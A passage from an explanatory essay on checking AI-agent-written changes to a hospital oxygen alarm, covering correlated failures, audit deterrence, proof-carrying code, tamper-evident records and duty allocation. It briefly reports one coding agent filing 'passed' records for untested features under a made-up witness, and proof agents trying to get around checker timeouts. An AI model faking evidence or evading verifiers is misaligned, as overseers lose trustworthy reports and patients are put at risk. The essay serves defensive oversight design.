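The figures in the last row hold if the operator's own tests are equally good at catching every kind of fault, and if the reused tests catch the same 800 harmful changes as the developer plus 20 others. The reused tests then add only 20 catches to the developer's 800, while the operator's own tests add 100, even though the reused tests catch 82% of harmful changes on their own and the operator's catch 50%. An operator should therefore judge a second check by what it finds among the faults that the first one missed.

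Two organisations can easily make the same mistakes without copying each other. In the 1980s, engineers hoped to make software more reliable by having separate teams write the same program and letting the versions vote on each answer. This works well if the versions fail independently, because two of them will rarely be wrong at once. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested that assumption with 27 student programmers at two American universities.

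Each programmer worked alone, using the same specification, to write a program that decides from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. Every program had to pass 200 random tests before the researchers accepted it. They then ran all 27 on a million more cases and compared the answers with those of a carefully tested reference program. Six programs never failed, and the rest were right on more than 99% of the cases.

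But two or more programs failed on the same case 1,255 times, compared with about 126 if failures had been independent (a figure implied by the paper's test statistic). In two cases, eight programs failed together. About half of the faults the researchers found involved more than one program. For example, to check whether three points lie on a straight line, a program has to allow for an angle of either 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one programmer forgot one of these. Using programmers from two universities didn't prevent shared mistakes either, because every shared fault in the preliminary analysis affected programs from both universities.

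The programs were short, at 327 to 1,004 lines, and the experiment covered only one problem. Some supporters of the voting method attacked the study. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, the researchers accused these critics of inaccuracy. The researchers had claimed only that nobody should calculate the method's reliability by assuming the programs fail independently, not that the method was useless.

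AI agents show the same pattern. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with the original specification, using 23 models and three programming languages. Of 69 programs, 48 passed the entry tests. Two or more of those programs then failed on the same case 429 times, compared with about 115 expected if failures were independent. Using different agents and languages did not eliminate these shared failures.

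Voting still helped a good deal. A single program failed on 387 of the million cases on average, while a group of three, deciding by majority, failed on 131. About 68% of the possible groups never failed. If the programs had failed independently, an average group of three would have failed on less than one case per million, according to a rough calculation from the expected number of shared failures. That is more than a hundred times fewer failures than actually occurred.

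Ron and colleagues attribute many of the shared failures to hard or ambiguous parts of the specification, whereas Knight and Leveson thought ambiguity did not contribute to the ones they found. The first explanation is especially worrying for the alarm, because if the supplier and the hospital both test against a requirement that omits repeated short dips, using different staff and different models will give them little protection.

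These experiments compared programs rather than checks, but test writers also have to work out what the software should do and which cases are tricky. The hospital is more likely to make different mistakes from the supplier if it starts from what its patients need, uses its own recordings, and writes down its expected answers before seeing the supplier's tests.

The hospital should then measure how often its own tests miss the same faults the supplier misses. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) distinguishes how differently programs are written from whether they fail on the same inputs, and whether they fail together matters more here. The hospital could put known faults into a copy of the software, see which ones the supplier misses, and count how many of those its own tests also miss.

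Such a measurement has limits. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments can't justify assuming independence where software has to be extremely reliable. If two checks each miss one fault in 1,000 and their misses are independent, both will miss the same fault once in a million. About 3,000 faults without a miss would be good evidence for a claim of one in 1,000, but 95% confidence in one in a million would take about three million faults without a joint miss, more than any hospital will ever have.

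### Making it expensive to skip a check

An auditor who examines 5% of changes can find at most about five of the 100 harmful changes that get past both the developer and a careful operator. Such an auditor is more useful for discouraging the other two from neglecting their own checks.

Suppose skipping a check saves the supplier $10,000, and an auditor looks at 5% of changes and recognises a skipped check 80% of the time. The chance of exposure is then 4%, so the supplier will expect to gain by skipping unless the penalty is more than $250,000 (10,000 ÷ 0.04). If the auditor looked at 20% of changes, the chance of exposure would rise to 16% and a penalty above $62,500 would be enough.

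If the supplier can't pay more than $100,000, a bigger fine won't help. The auditor would need a 10% chance of exposing each skipped check, so it would have to examine 12.5% of changes. Small suppliers may therefore need more frequent audits than large ones, even though they can least afford them.

The penalty also has to grow with the number of skipped checks. A supplier that skips 50 checks a year saves $500,000 and has an 87% chance of getting caught at least once (1 − 0.96⁵⁰ ≈ 0.87). If the only punishment is losing its certificate, the certificate must be worth more than about $575,000 to deter the supplier. Under that punishment, a supplier that skips some checks might as well skip them all. Penalizing each exposed case separately avoids this.

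Random selection matters because a supplier that can predict which changes the auditor will examine will check only those. The auditor can still examine a larger share of risky changes, as long as every change has some chance of selection. The reform that worked in Gujarat included repeat measurements, which likewise made cheating risky.

Large penalties are dangerous for honest suppliers if auditors make mistakes. If an auditor wrongly accuses a supplier over 0.5% of the changes the supplier did check, the penalty has to rise to about $286,000 (10,000 ÷ 0.035), and an honest supplier can expect to lose about $1,400 per change. Honest suppliers therefore need a reliable way to prove they ran their checks.

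### Sending a proof with the software

In 1997 the computer scientist George Necula described proof-carrying code, in which the producer of a program supplies a mathematical proof that the program obeys certain rules. The recipient doesn't have to trust the producer, because it can check the proof itself:

1. The recipient publishes its rules, for example that the program must never read or write memory outside its own area.
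2. The producer writes the program.
3. A tool works out from the program and the rules exactly what someone would have to prove.
4. The producer finds a proof and sends it with the program.
5. The recipient works out the required statement again from the program it received, and a small, simple checker confirms that each step of the proof follows.

Finding a proof can take a great deal of work, but checking one is quick and mechanical. The producer therefore finds the proof, and the recipient, which bears the risk, checks it and makes the final decision. If someone alters the program in transit, the proof will normally fail the check, and if it still passes, the altered program also obeys the rules.

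Proofs used to take too much work for most software, and AI agents may change that. *Agent-Driven Verification of Memory Safety for liblzma Decoder Components with VST* (2026) describes agents that write proofs about parts of a widely used compression library. The kernel of the Rocq proof assistant, a small trusted program, rechecks every proof that the system accepts. The agents may not change the trusted statements of what the code should do, or assume what they are supposed to prove. When the checker ran out of time, the agents sometimes mistook this for a broken tool and tried to get around it, but a bad proof produced this way does no harm if the kernel rejects it.

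A proof is useful only if it proves the right statement. In *Megrez* (2026), a system whose agent writes proofs in pure mathematics, a person confirms that each formal statement matches the textbook before the agent starts. The system then checks automatically that the agent hasn't weakened the statement or relied on an unproved one. The alarm supplier could prove that its software alerts whenever blood oxygen stays below 90% for ten seconds. With the thirty-second rule, that proof would fail immediately. But if the supplier changed the statement to thirty seconds, the proof would succeed, so someone who knows the ward has to read the statement and notice the problem.

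The proof also assumes the sensor readings are correct, so it doesn't cover what happens when a sensor slips and gives wrong ones. A useful statement to prove would be much harder to write for software that relies on a language model, because nobody can define "a good summary", for example, precisely enough for a proof.

Even a correct proof covers only the properties in its statement. In 2024 an attacker hid a backdoor in liblzma, the same compression library, using test files and a build script. A proof that the decoder never misuses memory would not have shown that the library was safe to install.

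### Change records that are hard to fake

For most software, the hospital will get evidence from tests, not proofs, and needs to know which version somebody tested. *Loop Engineering* (2026) proposes a record with six parts. For the alarm, it might read:

| Part of the record | Example |
| --- | --- |
| Claim | The new rule catches every dangerous dip that the old one caught on the opioid ward |
| Item tested | The alarm program |
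| Version | The program's digital fingerprint |
| Verifier | The hospital's replay system |
| Result | Failed: 14 of 400 dips missed |
| Time | 3 March, 14:20 |

The fingerprint, or hash, is a short code calculated from the program's contents, so changing one character gives a different code. McCann's system also records the old version's fingerprint and the difference between the two versions, so an investigator can see what the change replaced.

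An agent can fill in such a record without doing the work. According to *Nidus* (2026), one agent submitted records marked "passed" for features it had never tested, and named a "governance-audit" as the witness. The system's developers then accepted evidence only from a list of approved sources, and made a single tool run the tests, calculate the fingerprint and file the result. An agent can no longer file a result without running the tests, although it could still write poor tests.

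A digital signature shows who issued a record and reveals later changes to it. *Agentic process evidence* (2026) describes a check, outside the agent's control, that examines the signed record before release. It confirms that the signer is authorised, that the record concerns the software about to ship, and that the logs cited in the record match their fingerprints. If anything is missing or wrong, the check blocks the release. On GitHub, the code-hosting site, a required check counts as satisfied if its status is "skipped", so the evidence check has to report a failure when it finds no evidence.

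Someone could still delete an embarrassing record. Khan and K S make this detectable by putting each record's fingerprint into the next one, so that changing or removing an old record breaks the chain after it. Their prototype needed only a fifth of the space of the raw logs. It also left out the message text, which matters for privacy because 16 of the 45 sessions they studied contained strings that looked like passwords or access keys. But a supplier that holds the only copy could rebuild the entire chain. The hospital or the auditor should regularly receive the latest fingerprint, so that a rewritten history would fail to match the fingerprint they already hold.

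Records also can't show whether a test was worth running. They can settle whether a company skipped a check, because they prove which test somebody ran, on which version, and with what result.

### Approvals that lapse

Once every record includes the software version, an approval can expire automatically when the software changes. Under the rule in *Loop Engineering*, a task can close only if each required claim has a passing record for the current version. If the agent edits the alarm after the hospital's replay, the fingerprint changes and the replay no longer counts.

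The same idea prevents a mix-up when a new version appears during a review. Suppose a hospital manager is reading the results for version 41 when the agent produces version 42. In *LoopSkill* (2026), every request names the version it is meant for, and the system rejects the request if that version is out of date. The manager's approval of version 41 therefore can't release version 42.

Like the laboratory's certificate, an approval shouldn't lapse at every edit. Automatic tests can run again, but nurses who had to review hundreds of alerts after each spelling correction would soon approve without looking. Each claim could instead list the parts of the software it depends on, and its approval would lapse only when one of those parts changed. But if the supplier left the sensor code off the list for the alarm claim, that claim would stay approved even after a harmful change to the code.

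The fingerprint covers only the files it was computed from, so it should be computed from the whole baseline, including any agent's memory. The hospital can't fingerprint a model it uses over the internet, so for that model it still needs weekly replays and notice from the provider.

A test can also lose its value even if nobody edits it. *Bounded Loops* (2026) distinguishes a stale check, which starts to reject good work, from a hollow one, which still runs but no longer tests anything useful. People complain about stale checks, but nobody notices hollow ones because they keep passing. For example, if the supplier moved the alert delay into a new settings file, a test of the old file would still pass. The paper suggests running the same set of known faults against each check as the software changes. If an unedited check catches fewer of them over time, the software around it has probably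 changed.

### Who does what for one alarm change

Suppose the supplier's agent proposes the thirty-second rule again, this time under a proper agreement. Reed and colleagues suggest dividing responsibility according to what each organisation contributed, knew, controlled and could have prevented. Applied to the alarm, that might give the following duties:

| Duty | Who carries it out | Who answers if it fails |
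| --- | --- | --- |
| Say which wards use the alarm and supply recordings from the riskiest ones | The hospital's alarm manager | The hospital |
| Turn that information into written requirements, including a limit on missed dips | The supplier's safety lead | The supplier |
| Review the agent's code and test it against those limits | An engineer and a separate reviewer | The supplier |
| Warn the supplier about known faults in the coding model | The model provider | The model provider, to the supplier |
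| Tell hospitals what changed and keep the old version available | The supplier | The supplier |
| Replay both rules on the hospital's own recordings, check connected systems and decide whether to install | The alarm manager, with nurses | The hospital |
| Check a random sample of both organisations' records and repeat some tests | The laboratory | The laboratory, for the work it reported |
| Watch for missed dips after installation and restore the old rule if necessary | The alarm manager | The hospital |
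| Repair or withdraw a faulty rule at every hospital | The supplier | The supplier |
| Compensate an injured patient | The supplier or its insurer | The supplier, which may recover a share from others |

One organisation answers for each duty, even when several people do the work. The agreement should also assign any unlisted duty to the supplier, because the supplier chose to make the change and is the only one that can stop it everywhere.

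If the hospital sent recordings from the opioid ward and the supplier didn't use them, the supplier should answer for the missed dips. The hospital should still explain why its own replay didn't find the dips, but this doesn't reduce what the supplier has to explain.

If the supplier asked the hospital for its high-risk uses and the hospital never mentioned the ward, the hospital should be accountable for that omission. If the supplier didn't ask, it failed to write proper requirements, and the fact that the hospital had the information is no excuse.

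The hospital might approve the ten-second version and then lengthen the delay to thirty seconds itself because nurses are tired of false alarms. The approval then lapses, and if the hospital keeps using the software, it should answer for the new setting. The supplier should answer only for whether it clearly warned against such a change.

The laboratory might report that the supplier had run every required test when half of the records were missing. The laboratory should answer for that report, but its mistake shouldn't excuse the supplier for skipping the tests. Otherwise, the supplier would have a reason to choose a careless laboratory.

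In all these cases the patient should be able to ask the hospital for an explanation, because she may never have heard of the supplier or the laboratory. The hospital will need a contract that lets it obtain their records. The nurse on duty should explain what she saw and did, but she shouldn't have to answer for an alert the software never gave.

Finally, a patient might be harmed by a pattern of dips that no recording contained, even if everyone did their work well. Nobody would deserve blame, but the supplier's insurer should still pay her, and the supplier and the hospital should explain what they tested and why it wasn't enough. If she agrees, they should add her recording to the tests that every later version has to pass.
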